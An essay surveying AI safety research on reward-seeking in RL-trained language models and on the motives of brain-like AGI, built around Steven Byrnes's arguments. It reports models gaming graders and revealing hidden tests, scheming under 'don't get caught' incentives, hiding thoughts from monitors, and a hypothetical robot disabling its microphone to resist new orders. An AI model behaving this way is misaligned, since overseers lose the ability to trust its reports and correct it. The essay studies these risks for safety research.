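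These results cover only coding and closely related tasks, and on two of the four main sets the evidence for a rise was mixed. The o3 versions also weren't the model OpenAI released. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. The size of the effect also varies between models. Other researchers had trained two open models to cheat on tests, and both favoured the grader more than the originals did. The average gap rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

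Publicly available models show signs of the same problem. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In 2023, Christiano thought LLM agents might become as useful as people before they exploited rewards in any serious way. Critics replied that developers would turn to end-to-end RL on complicated tasks, and developers have since done so.

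### Why more varied training could make it worse

A model that practises on a thousand kinds of task could learn a separate skill for each, but it could also learn the single habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying that. It would practise this habit, known as reward-seeking, on every task, but each skill on only one. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch from 2026, shows how reward-seeking could become dominant even if it starts out rare. In the sketch, this eventually happens as the number of different tasks grows, provided that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. The sketch makes strong assumptions, which its author admits are unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that does the same task by thinking about the grader.

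Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this approach into a way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for developers, because they need variety to make a model general and usually add more of it when a model has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of examples.

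A model could also be dangerous without seeking reward in this sense. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes imagines a powerful RL agent whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent might force the user to exercise forever, under threat of death, without considering how its reward is computed. A low score on Højmark and colleagues' test would not rule out this danger.

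### Whether good behaviour survives

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the o3 effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after RL on checkable tasks ("RLVR" in the title). This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, to produce the effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that such training always leads to reward-seeking.

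Developers can also use RL to reward good conduct directly. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in health, science and education, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. On more than 50 tests of good behaviour, these models showed broad improvements over comparison models trained with the same amount of computation. This is probably the best evidence that heavy RL is compatible with decent behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens when the same model also gets a great deal of RL that rewards only success.

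In another technique, inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so a model that takes it isn't learning to defy its instructions. Partly because of such methods, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that models will come to pursue reward or something like it. Højmark and colleagues agree that inoculation can help but note that it sometimes leaves unwanted behaviour. The safety group Geodesic is working on the stage before heavy RL begins. Its *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process, which suggests that good habits might last if they are common enough at the start, though bad habits could benefit in the same way.

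Everyday experience with LLM agents has been reassuring. Liron, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, told Byrnes that Anthropic's coding agent was easier to direct than expected. It did hours of skilled work, stopped, and waited for the next instruction. Liron called this a slight but significant reason for optimism. It is evidence that agents can be useful without being unruly, but a reward-seeking model would also behave well while it expected good behaviour to earn a reward. Researchers can't always tell whether that is happening. OpenAI found that by the end of one RL run focused on capabilities, the model reasoned so elaborately about how it might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it was treating a situation as a test.

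The case for LLMs is therefore strongest when a model's behavior still comes mostly from imitation. Light RL may only select among the humanlike characters learned in pretraining, but with heavy RL the model may end up resembling none of them. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a 2026 forum post, asks how much RL it takes to cause that shift and how to measure it. Nobody has a good answer yet, and developers are still increasing the amount of RL they use.

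Byrnes rejects the advice to build AGI from LLMs instead of brain-like methods, for three reasons. He thinks LLMs probably can't become AGI, and that if they did, they would go on to invent the more dangerous kind. His third reason, which he considers the most important, applies even if the first two are wrong. An LLM that could found a company and run it for years would probably have learned to do so through far more RL than today's models receive, and it would have to keep learning on the job. Its behaviour would then depend much less on human text, which is what makes today's models mild.

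## The case for holding brain-like AI back until it can be made safe

The worry that a loose copy of the brain might be the worst kind of AI to build is older than LLMs and grew out of a debate about whole brain emulation. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. Emulation is appealing because a software copy of a kind person might stay kind. But the poll shows only what a small group believed, and research on emulation could also lead to a loose copy of the brain instead.

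By 2011 the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the risks of advanced AI, already advised against speeding up some kinds of research. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* records an online discussion of the report from its workshop that year. One reader asked whether the report's argument also counted against speeding up AI designed from scratch. The reply was yes, with a reference to an earlier paper by Yudkowsky that made the same recommendation. So it might be better to take even the safest route slowly.

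### Bostrom's ranking

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any brain faithfully, was probably less safe than either emulating a particular brain or designing an AI from scratch. He was referring to the algorithm, not to neuromorphic chips. Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI is similar, but it also includes methods that engineers reinvent without looking at the brain.

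One reason was that people can succeed in copying the brain without understanding it. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom likened this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. People who assemble an AI from parts of the brain's design might get it working without knowing why it works, whereas people who design one from first principles have to know what they are doing, and might even prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more intelligent.

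An emulation would also be hard to understand, but it might make up for that by keeping the motives of the person scanned. A loose copy wouldn't have human motives by default, so it could be as hard to understand as a brain and care about nothing that people care about. Bostrom was comparing averages, and he allowed that some AIs designed from scratch would be less safe than some loose copies. He had doubts about emulation too, because people can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows how even a good person would behave with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world.

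The ranking mattered because a project aiming for emulation might produce brain-like AI by accident. To emulate a brain, researchers would need detailed scans and working models of its circuits. Engineers could use these to work out how the cortex learns, and might then build a brain-like AI before anyone could emulate a whole brain. Bostrom called such a link a "technology coupling", a term he credited to Carl Shulman.

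Suppose, for illustration, that AI designed from scratch carries a 35% risk of catastrophe, brain-like AI 60%, and emulation 10%. After emulation, people would still go on to build the more powerful AI from scratch, but the emulations' help would lower the risk of that step to 20%. Bostrom's formula for two risky steps, p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂, gives a total of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%, so emulation first looks safer than building AI from scratch directly. But if a push for emulation has a probability q of producing brain-like AI instead, the risk rises to 0.28 + 0.32q. Once q passes about 22%, the risk exceeds 35% and the push does more harm than good.

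That threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the risk from brain-like AI is 45% instead of 60%, the threshold rises from 22% to 41%. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group, warns that Bostrom's chapter may be similarly brittle because it relies on so many detailed lines of reasoning.

### Replies to Bostrom

Daniel Eth, then a researcher at Yale, agreed that brain-like AI was the least safe kind but thought that emulation should still come first. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) plotted safety against resemblance to a brain as a J-shaped curve. The curve starts with AI designed from scratch, which is least like a brain. Safety falls as AI becomes more brain-like, because it gets messier and harder to align with chosen values. Safety climbs above its starting point only when the AI is close enough to a faithful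 copy of a brain to have compassion and other human values.

Eth didn't base the curve on measurements, but it shows a gap in McCaleb's hope that a more brain-like AI would be less alien. Making a design more brain-like doesn't necessarily make it safer, because it can gain the brain's complexity long before it gains human kindness.

Eth proposed reaching emulation without stopping at brain-like AI by developing tiny probes that could record activity in living brains at the scale of single synapses. Emulation needs that detail more than brain-like AI does, because brain-like AI mostly requires understanding the brain's principles. But Eth also expected the probes to benefit neuroscience broadly, which would help brain-like AI too, so it is unclear which would arrive first. Bostrom similarly thought it better to fund scanning than models of how neurons compute. Astera and Flourish are looking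 for the brain's principles, the kind of knowledge both writers were wary of, and they want brain-like AI for its own sake. Brain-like AI would therefore no longer arrive as an accidental by-product of work on emulation.

Another reply, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), disputes that brain-like AGI is inherently more dangerous. It argues that people could predict such an AI's behaviour much as they predict one another's, because its design would draw on human cognition. It also suggests that social drives may be essential for developing humanlike abilities and could be a basis for making the AI friendly. One of the paper's co-authors has since decided that this isn't enough. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people behave well partly because of the society around them, which an AGI wouldn't share.

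LLMs have changed the comparison more than any of these replies have. Bostrom favoured AI designed from scratch because its makers would have to understand it, but nobody writes an LLM's knowledge or goals by hand. He also disliked approaches that use massive computing power in place of insight, and LLM training uses a great deal of computing power. Brain-like AI is therefore no longer clearly worse than its main rival in how well its makers would understand it. But it compares less well on motives than it did in 2014, because an LLM picks up many human habits by default. The remaining support for Bostrom's ranking is mostly about motives, which are also Byrnes's main concern.

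### Byrnes's argument for waiting

Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI is where AI is heading, whatever LLMs achieve first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he notes that the human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and none has led to anything better than a toy simulation. Yet the cortex can learn to do science and run companies, so a far more powerful learning method than today's must exist. Byrnes expects it to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. Many researchers are looking for it, and he expects somebody to find it.

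This argument shows that a better method exists, but not that LLMs will fall short without it. To argue that they will, Byrnes described a thought experiment to Liron in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people. Human societies built language, science and an economy under roughly those conditions. Byrnes doubts that LLMs could, because what they discover while working isn't added to their weights. Liron suggested a simple fix, which was to have another program take notes on what the LLM learns and retrain it every few days. Byrnes thinks that if anyone did get LLMs to keep learning in an open-ended way, the result would be less friendly than today's models.

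Recent progress makes it harder to be confident that LLMs will fall short. Byrnes admitted to Liron that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have expected LLMs to be less capable than they are now. He still expects them to struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data, and he could be right about the sealed box. But even if an LLM can't build up a science alone, it might help people find the brain's learning method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects LLMs to be useful in that search, though only as research tools.

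Whoever discovered how to build brain-like AI would need to give it a reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows a safe one. He expects that without a breakthrough the AI would be ruthless. He also expects it to become superintelligent soon after it first looks impressive, on hardware that a great many groups could afford. If all this is right, people would have little chance to watch weak versions fail and correct them, and would have to rely mostly on what they already knew about reward functions at the time of the discovery.

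Byrnes therefore thinks it would be better, other things being equal, for AGI to come later, though he doesn't want to rule it out forever. He "desperately" hopes that the people trying to work out how the cortex learns "continue to fail", at least until there is a much better plan for making the result safe.

Byrnes doubts that regulation can delay brain-like AI long enough to make it safe. He worries about researchers who try out small models and publish papers and code, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to control that work. He also fears that campaigns against LLMs help people working on alternatives, who can agree that LLMs are bad and offer their own approach as the solution, using words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He considers most of these researchers sincere but mistaken. George's hope for more transparent and controllable architectures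 fits this pattern, although that doesn't make it wrong.

Delay could make brain-like AGI more dangerous, because computer chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. The danger is greater if, as Byrnes assumes, brain-like AGI needs little hardware, since a method discovered in 2040 could then spread faster and further than the same method discovered today. Bostrom made a similar point about hardware in general, arguing that a surplus would make the jump to superintelligence more abrupt. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the extra years of safety research reduce the danger by more than the extra hardware increases it. Byrnes believes they would, because he thinks researchers are making progress on safety but are nowhere near ready.

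### How pessimistic Byrnes is

Byrnes complained about the question and gave Liron the 90% estimate only because he had to pick a number. He added that prediction is hard and that the figure partly reflects his own trouble imagining how things could go well. He compared himself to someone watching a film in which the hero is trapped with no visible way out, though a film audience knows that the screenwriters have probably thought of something. He also said that people should work to improve the outcome whatever they think the odds are.

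The 90% is a forecast for AI as a whole, and it depends heavily on his expectation that a new and more dangerous kind of AI will replace LLMs. It therefore doesn't measure how much risk a funder would add by supporting brain-like research. The forecast is also far from the usual view among his colleagues. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he is baffled that so many reasonable people put the chance of disaster at 50% or less.

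Byrnes is much closer to Yudkowsky, who for years described a small team building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months and then wipes out humanity. Byrnes accepts most of this story, but doesn't think the AI would need to redesign itself to become superintelligent so quickly. His account of the brain also gives more reason for hope about the AI's motives.

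Yudkowsky has often used evolution as a warning. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception. On Byrnes's account of the brain, however, evolution influenced behaviour in two steps. It shaped the innate drives, and those drives then trained each person's value function over a lifetime. Either step could go wrong. A taste for sweetness is only a rough guide to nourishing food, and a person with that taste may learn to love diet cola, which contains almost no nourishment. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the drives themselves, as a reward function, so only the second step could go wrong.

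Removing a step helps because programmers can aim directly at a trait such as honesty, which evolution could favour only when it helped people reproduce. But nobody knows how to control the remaining step, from reward function to learned values. Programmers may also get far fewer attempts than evolution, which tested drives over a vast number of generations.

Byrnes's more direct reason for thinking the problem can be solved is that most people aren't ruthless, even though the human brain learns from reward and plans ahead, as a brain-like AGI would. Some set of drives must therefore produce tolerable behaviour, at least in people who grow up among other people. Byrnes spent years trying to understand how human social instincts work, and in the months before his interview for the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he began translating what he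 had learned into reward functions for AI. In the interview, he separates two goals for this work. "Controlled AGI" would have the motives its designers chose, while "social-instinct AGI" would have drives resembling those behind human sociability.

### The disagreement with Dileep George

Byrnes set out his preferred order of research most directly in an open reply to Dileep George, who was then at DeepMind and had discussed AI's future in an interview. The two agree about much of the science. Both think LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm for powerful AGI. George has compared LLMs to airships, companies such as OpenAI to the successful zeppelin makers of the early 1900s, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. Both also suspect that general intelligence comes from a single learning algorithm used throughout most of the cortex. Byrnes wants people to be ready in case George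 discovers that algorithm, as he hopes to.

Byrnes asked George to work on an AGI's motives before returning to the cortex. He couldn't recall George ever discussing the subject, so he replied to several positions George might hold. One is Hawkins's idea of building an AI without drives. Byrnes thinks people will want AI that can invent new sciences and design factories, and that no AI will do these things unless it wants to. He adds that even learning needs motivation, since people become very good at mathematics partly by wanting to think about it all the time.

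George might instead expect good motives to develop naturally. Byrnes gives the counterexample of MuZero, a game-playing program. If programmers always set its reward to zero, it would act at random forever and never start trying to help anyone.

A more plausible hope is that the solution will become obvious once researchers understand the cortex. Byrnes answers that even a complete account of the cortex wouldn't explain the innate drives, and that researchers should study the hypothalamus and brainstem instead. His answer depends on how he divides the brain, which is disputed. If the evolutionary psychologists are right about the cortex, George's research could help with safety.

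In the interview, George expected people to notice problems and adapt as AI gradually develops. He hoped to keep strong AI "as a tool, not a successor". Byrnes points out that people have noticed plenty of serious problems, including climate change and the threat of nuclear war, without solving them. Even agreements can fail, as when the Soviet Union ratified the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued a huge weapons programme. A company could likewise make money from AIs that cared nothing for people, as long as they behaved for now, while everyone else shared the danger.

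Byrnes admits that he picked examples to suit his argument, and George could answer with problems that people did solve, such as the damage to the ozone layer. LLMs also give George some support, because companies have released them in stages and corrected some faults along the way. But Byrnes's main fear is that brain-like AGI would leave very little time for this kind of adaptation.

The statements about transparency and control that accompanied George's move to Astera don't make clear what goals he thinks an AGI should have. Byrnes was also working at Astera in February 2026, so the foundation was funding both sides of the disagreement at the same time. But Byrnes's argument was about which kind of research should finish first. Astera intends to publish its results, so if George's team found the cortex's algorithm before anyone had a safe reward function, other groups could start building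 with it as soon as it was published.

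## Whether its motives would be humanlike

People mean different things when they hope that a brain-like AGI would have safe motives. Some expect an AI that perceives and learns like a person to end up wanting roughly what people want, without being designed to. Hawkins expects it to want nothing unless its designers add drives. Byrnes expects it to want whatever its reward function trains it to want, which could be good if the designers knew what reward function to write. Astera could safely leave motives off its research agenda if the AI would develop humanlike motives automatically or have none, but not if Byrnes is right.

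### A cortex without drives

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins compares the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to a map. A map can show how to reach a place but has no wish to go there, and people can use it for good or ill. In his account, drives come from older parts of the brain, so a machine copy of the neocortex alone would lack the ones that make people dangerous. He also doubts the familiar story of a machine that pursues one goal and can't be stopped, because its designers would have to make it accept a first order and ignore all later ones. It would also have to seize enough of the world's resources to defeat every attempt to switch it off.

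Byrnes agrees that intelligence and goals are separate things but replies, as he did to George, that people want machines to do work. Hawkins imagines robots building a settlement on Mars and says nobody would want to find them lying around in the sun. He illustrates how the brain settles on a plan with an imagined conversation between the neocortex and the older brain. The neocortex suggests a route to food that crosses a field where tigers live, the older brain reacts with alarm, and the person drops the plan. In a Mars robot, engineers would have to write the part that reacts to proposed plans.

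That part would probably be simple code, because a component clever enough to understand Mars would need motives of its own. But the code still has to approve sensible steps towards the settlement. Suppose the robot lacks a lubricant for a gear in the settlement's oxygen machine. The code has no concept of a lubricant, so it can only learn by association that one pattern in the artificial neocortex tends to lead to the gear and another to the oxygen machine, and these learned associations are the robot's value function.

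The AI's motives could go wrong in two ways. First, the code may define success badly. Byrnes gives the example of an AI chief executive rewarded only for raising the share price. The AI makes good decisions for a year or two while secretly working out how to hack the stock exchange. Second, the AI may learn values that differ from what the code rewards. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book recommends using the neocortex to thwart the older brain that trained it.

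A machine could learn to avoid later orders without anyone programming it to ignore them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. It sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead, and predicts that after hearing the order it will want to fetch tea and the coffee will never arrive. Because it still wants coffee now, it rates that outcome as bad and looks for a better plan, such as switching off its microphone. The general point, usually credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running, keeps its goal and has plenty of resources. A machine could therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake, much as someone who doesn't care about money still earns enough to pay the rent.

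Hawkins expects designers to add safety features, as carmakers add automatic brakes. Byrnes would add them too, but doubts they would last. For example, a module that stops a robot from copying its own code would prevent early accidents, but a much cleverer robot that wanted to copy itself would look for a way round the module unless it also wanted the module to keep working.

Another option is to build the cortex without rewards and use it only to answer questions. Byrnes liked this idea for a month or two, then gave it up, partly because a system that learns only by checking its predictions can't learn what to do. The prediction "I will move my arm" comes true whenever the system acts on it, whether or not moving the arm was wise. The same problem affects choices about what to think. A mathematician who tries a proof strategy and fails becomes less likely to try it on similar problems,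 which Byrnes regards as a small piece of reinforcement learning. Pretrained LLMs do skilled work without learning this way only because they imitate people who did learn this way.

A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence) suggested a compromise in which engineers would train a complete agent, discard the part that makes decisions, and connect the remaining world model to a conventional planning program. This might make an excellent self-driving car. Byrnes replied that the commercial pressure is to build AIs that act on their own and keep learning. Jeff Bezos earned about $250 billion, so a hundred AIs with his abilities could in principle earn $25 trillion, but only if they had both traits. Hawkins is therefore probably right about a cortex on its own, but companies would have a very large incentive to build something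 else.

### Knowing what people want

A brain-like AGI would learn a great deal about people, but it might not come to care about them. In Byrnes's example, an observer watching Ahmed queue for ice cream gains only information, which doesn't make the observer want Ahmed to enjoy the ice cream. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes compares this to watching water run over a cliff, which doesn't make anyone want to jump. Understanding Ahmed's thoughts doesn't make the observer care about him either, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking.

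Most people's social drives make them react to what they notice about others. They feel sorry for someone who looks sad, or decide that only losers would join a particular queue. Byrnes thinks that people mistake the absence of these drives for a rare defect because nearly everyone has them, and that any planner would lack them unless someone built them in.

Psychopathy is the closest human case. Byrnes describes psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others but only made them better at faking empathy. Psychopathy seriously challenges the expectation that humanlike perception will bring humanlike concern, because a psychopath has a human cortex, a human body and usually a human upbringing. It is weaker evidence about how an AI would behave, because psychopaths vary a good deal and many are not especially ruthless.

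Byrnes has also argued with Matthew Barnett about whether an agent would cooperate out of habit. If an agent cooperates only for what it gains, and cooperation serves its interests in 95% of situations, it has a reason to learn to recognize the other 5%. People often cooperate even when it doesn't serve their interests, but Byrnes thinks the expectation that the agent would do the same also comes from human social instincts.

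*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* turns these points into a general argument. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds ones that work. Byrnes knows of two possible explanations. The AI may imitate skilled people, in which case it also picks up some of their decency, as LLMs do. Or it may want particular outcomes and search for whatever actions produce them. Byrnes calls this consequentialism, and thinks it leads to extreme actions even when the aims are mild. An AI that wants its user to be happy would look for the plan that makes happiness most certain, which might be to drug the user by force.

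Small RL programs have behaved like this for years. One that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. This shows that RL exploits gaps in a reward function. But the program had no concept of what its makers wanted, so it is weak evidence about how an AI would behave if it understood people well and its makers had tried to reward it for caring.

### What Byrnes's critics say

People are the obvious counterexample, but Byrnes replies that an AI won't have their social instincts unless somebody works out how to provide them. His critics mostly accept that people have such instincts but disagree about how hard it would be to get the same result in a machine.

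One commenter thinks no special circuit is necessary. Human ancestors did better if others saw them as good allies, and the easiest way to seem like a good ally was to be one, because people read each other well and keeping up a false story takes effort. The commenter adds that an AI's overseers could check it more closely than any suspicious friend could, by looking inside it, recording everything it does and rerunning the same situation with small changes. If they selected AIs for good conduct under that much scrutiny, honesty might be the most successful strategy.

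Byrnes doubts that deception takes much mental effort, since people easily keep two stories in mind when they discuss a television character and then the actor who plays the part. He thinks lying tires most people because it upsets them, and that it wouldn't upset an agent without social instincts. He also points out that evolution selected among many reward functions, whereas AI developers usually write one and train the AI on it.

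This rests on a more general claim that ruthlessness should do at least as well as love. A person whose only aim was to have many grandchildren could copy every useful thing a loving parent does, and stop whenever it ceased to be useful. Byrnes admits that human evolution seems to count against this, because it did produce love. He thinks this happened because evolution had no way to build in a drive for grandchildren as such, and because people plan too poorly to have acted on one effectively. He expects neither limit to apply to a superintelligence. He may be right about superintelligence, but the first brain-like AGIs might also be poor at long-term deception, which would give overseers a chance to catch them.

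Another commenter notes that a planner pursues whatever its value function rates highly, not outcomes in the world directly. The value function works on concepts the system has learned, which could include loyalty, prudence and keeping promises. A determined planner might still find plans that score well as "loyal" only because its model of the world is wrong. But an AI that makes this mistake would also fail at ordinary work, so developers would have to solve part of the problem to make the product useful. The idea is promising, but it doesn't explain how to make the value function favor loyalty rather than something similar, such as seeming loyal.

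When asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described results that would confuse him, though he added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from random weights purely by RL on checkable tasks, and got something that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if heavy RL made a model's reasoning stop resembling any language and the model still behaved decently. LLM developers could run these experiments without building a brain-like AGI.

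### Rewarding what people can see

If motives have to come from the reward function, the simplest plan is to reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the AI does and the results, not on what the AI is thinking. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviourist, and that all behaviourist reward functions would eventually produce an AI that pretends to be docile while waiting for a chance to misbehave.

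The difficulty is that overseers can punish only the lies they discover. For illustration, suppose a lie gains the AI 10 points of reward and a discovered lie costs it 50. If overseers discover a fraction p of lies, the average reward for lying is:

10 − 50p

This is positive whenever p is below 20%. An AI that lies only when the risk of discovery is under 20% will therefore get more reward than one that never lies, and training will favour it. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers the threshold to 5% but doesn't remove it. The AI learns the rule "don't get caught", and overseers who see only its behaviour will have trouble telling this from honesty.

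Some versions of o3 kept their promises mainly when they thought the grader valued honesty, which suggests that LLM developers face the same ambiguity. But an LLM already has good habits, so its feedback training can be gentle. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would start without such habits, so its rewards would have to build all of its competent behaviour, and gentle training would leave it "writhing around". He also thinks that replacing hand-written rules with a network trained to recognise good behaviour wouldn't help, because a capable planner would search for ways to fool the network.

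A non-behaviourist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. People seem to have something like this, since someone who considers lying to a friend may feel bad before telling the lie. Byrnes thinks the reward needs to respond to the agent's belief that another person is happy or suffering. The agent then gains less by faking evidence of someone's happiness, just as a man who forges a thank-you letter from a friend doesn't come to believe that the friend is grateful.

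This doesn't solve the problem by itself. The reward code would need to recognise the relevant thoughts inside a system that keeps changing, and the agent might learn to think in ways that the code doesn't recognise. Byrnes similarly argues that if developers punish the AI whenever interpretability tools detect scheming, they may be training it to hide its thoughts. He accepts that his pessimistic argument also applies to at least some non-behaviourist rewards.

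His hope still rests on the human example. *Reward Function Design* (2025) asks what general principle makes social instincts work, and whether it would apply to machines. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, published alongside it, calls for a research community devoted to the question. He guesses that perhaps a thousand times as much money and effort goes into making RL agents more powerful as into making them safe.

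The human example doesn't settle whether a brain-like AI would have humanlike motives. People acquire their morals while growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, and Byrnes says that, for all he knows, this upbringing is essential.

### How much of the social instincts is understood

Byrnes gives his fullest plan for using these instincts in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which builds on his 2024 sketch of the underlying brain circuits. He thinks four of the most important social drives come from closely related mechanisms. The drives differ in whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and in whether the person believes that someone is thinking about them.

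| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing how the other person feels | Sympathy Reward: the friend's pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's distress feels good |
| Noticing how the other person feels about oneself | Approval Reward: being liked and admired feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

An engineer could leave out spite by having the AI treat everyone as a friend. An AI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But Byrnes thinks people sympathise partly by briefly simulating the other person's emotions, so an AI that lacked an emotion might fail to recognise it in others. Designers might therefore have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

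Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes wants to balance it with Approval Reward, which in people grows into pride, a self-image and respect for what others want. Someone who takes pride in being honest has a reason not to lie, whatever a particular lie would achieve. Since a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a very strong one would take over, Byrnes argues that some strength in between must influence the AI without overriding its other motives. He doesn't know what that strength is, and his argument doesn't show that the safe range is wide enough to hit.

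To build the two rewards into an AGI, engineers would need to do roughly the following:

1. Give the AI concepts of human emotions, and label them so that the reward code can find them. Programmers might let the AI watch people on YouTube and then search its world model for the concepts it has formed.
2. Make sure it applies those concepts when it meets or thinks about people. Detectors for faces and speech could help, as similar reflexes seem to in the brain.
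3. Connect the concepts to reward. Watching videos could train sympathy, but approval requires live conversation with people who react to the AI.

The plan has many gaps. A full working model of human emotions would help with finding the concepts, but nobody has one. The AI might also feel nothing for people, as most people feel nothing for bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People themselves change their minds about what deserves concern, sometimes after reading one blog post, as has happened with bees.

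The "don't get caught" problem could also arise in an AI that wants its supervisor's approval, even though this plan is meant to avoid it. If the supervisor is called Hugh, the AI may learn to behave in ways that Hugh likes, or it may learn to be the kind of AI that Hugh would like if he knew everything about it. Hugh's approval doesn't always involve honesty. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest helps it predict how Hugh will react.

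Byrnes prefers to start from a desire that has nothing to do with people. Someone who loves wine is likely to admire other wine lovers, and then to take pride in being one. Similarly, an AI that hated being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in its own honesty and insight. Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty. He admits that he doesn't yet understand the mechanism clearly, and that he may find the idea attractive because it is familiar.

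He would use such an AI to work out how the world should protect itself from dangerous superintelligence, and to tell people what it concluded. This is his favourite of the plans he has considered, although he writes that "I hate it and expect it to fail". He says it falls far short of a worked-out design, which would list its assumptions and include a test for each. The claim that designers could give a brain-like AGI good motives is therefore, for now, a research proposal, and the part about the brain is one researcher's theory.

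### When nobody can punish it

An AI's motives also have to persist as it becomes more powerful. Byrnes noticed that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. If honesty generally works like that, an AI might stop being honest once it was so capable that nobody could ever catch it.

Byrnes tentatively thinks that some motives can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and no one tries to brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes is also willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right, which suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about being liked. But people's behavior does deteriorate when they have no social contact or have unchecked power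 over others. Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he says stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power, but Lee is only one example, and his power was never absolute.

### Motives that change with learning

Even an AI that started with good motives might not keep them. A brain-like AGI would never stop learning, so it would keep coming up with new plans and new ways of thinking about the world. Byrnes says that an AGI with good intentions at one moment becomes "a different AGI as you run it". Even if its makers tested it thoroughly, its motives could change within a few months.

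LLM researchers worry that a model will learn the wrong goal in training and then act on it after release, when training has stopped. A brain-like AGI has an advantage here because it learns continually. If it does something its reward function scores badly, its value function changes straight away. Byrnes says this correction comes too late if the action can't be undone, as when an AI edits its own reward function or sends a copy of itself elsewhere. He adds that it never comes if the AI avoids the experience that would have changed it, just as some people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

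Constant correction also helps only while the reward function remains a good guide. Suppose developers use human-labelled examples to train an AI to react badly to dishonesty. If they keep training it on new labels, the AI will eventually encounter technologies and situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by honesty. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reaction may become linked to something other than dishonesty. Byrnes considers both options unacceptable and hasn't found an alternative.

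A related dilemma is whether an AI's values should be able to change. An AI with changeable values might eventually decide that torture is fine, but one with fixed values can't improve morally and may cope badly with a world its makers never imagined. Byrnes notes that human societies face both dilemmas too. He leans towards letting an AI's values change, as people's do, and hopes that an AI with foresight would take care to preserve the ones that mattered to it.

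One critic, who has LLM-based AGI in mind, is more optimistic and thinks it more than 50% likely that a good character would survive if developers instilled it early and kept reinforcing it. People interpret new experiences in light of the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. An AI might likewise check each thing it learns against its existing character.

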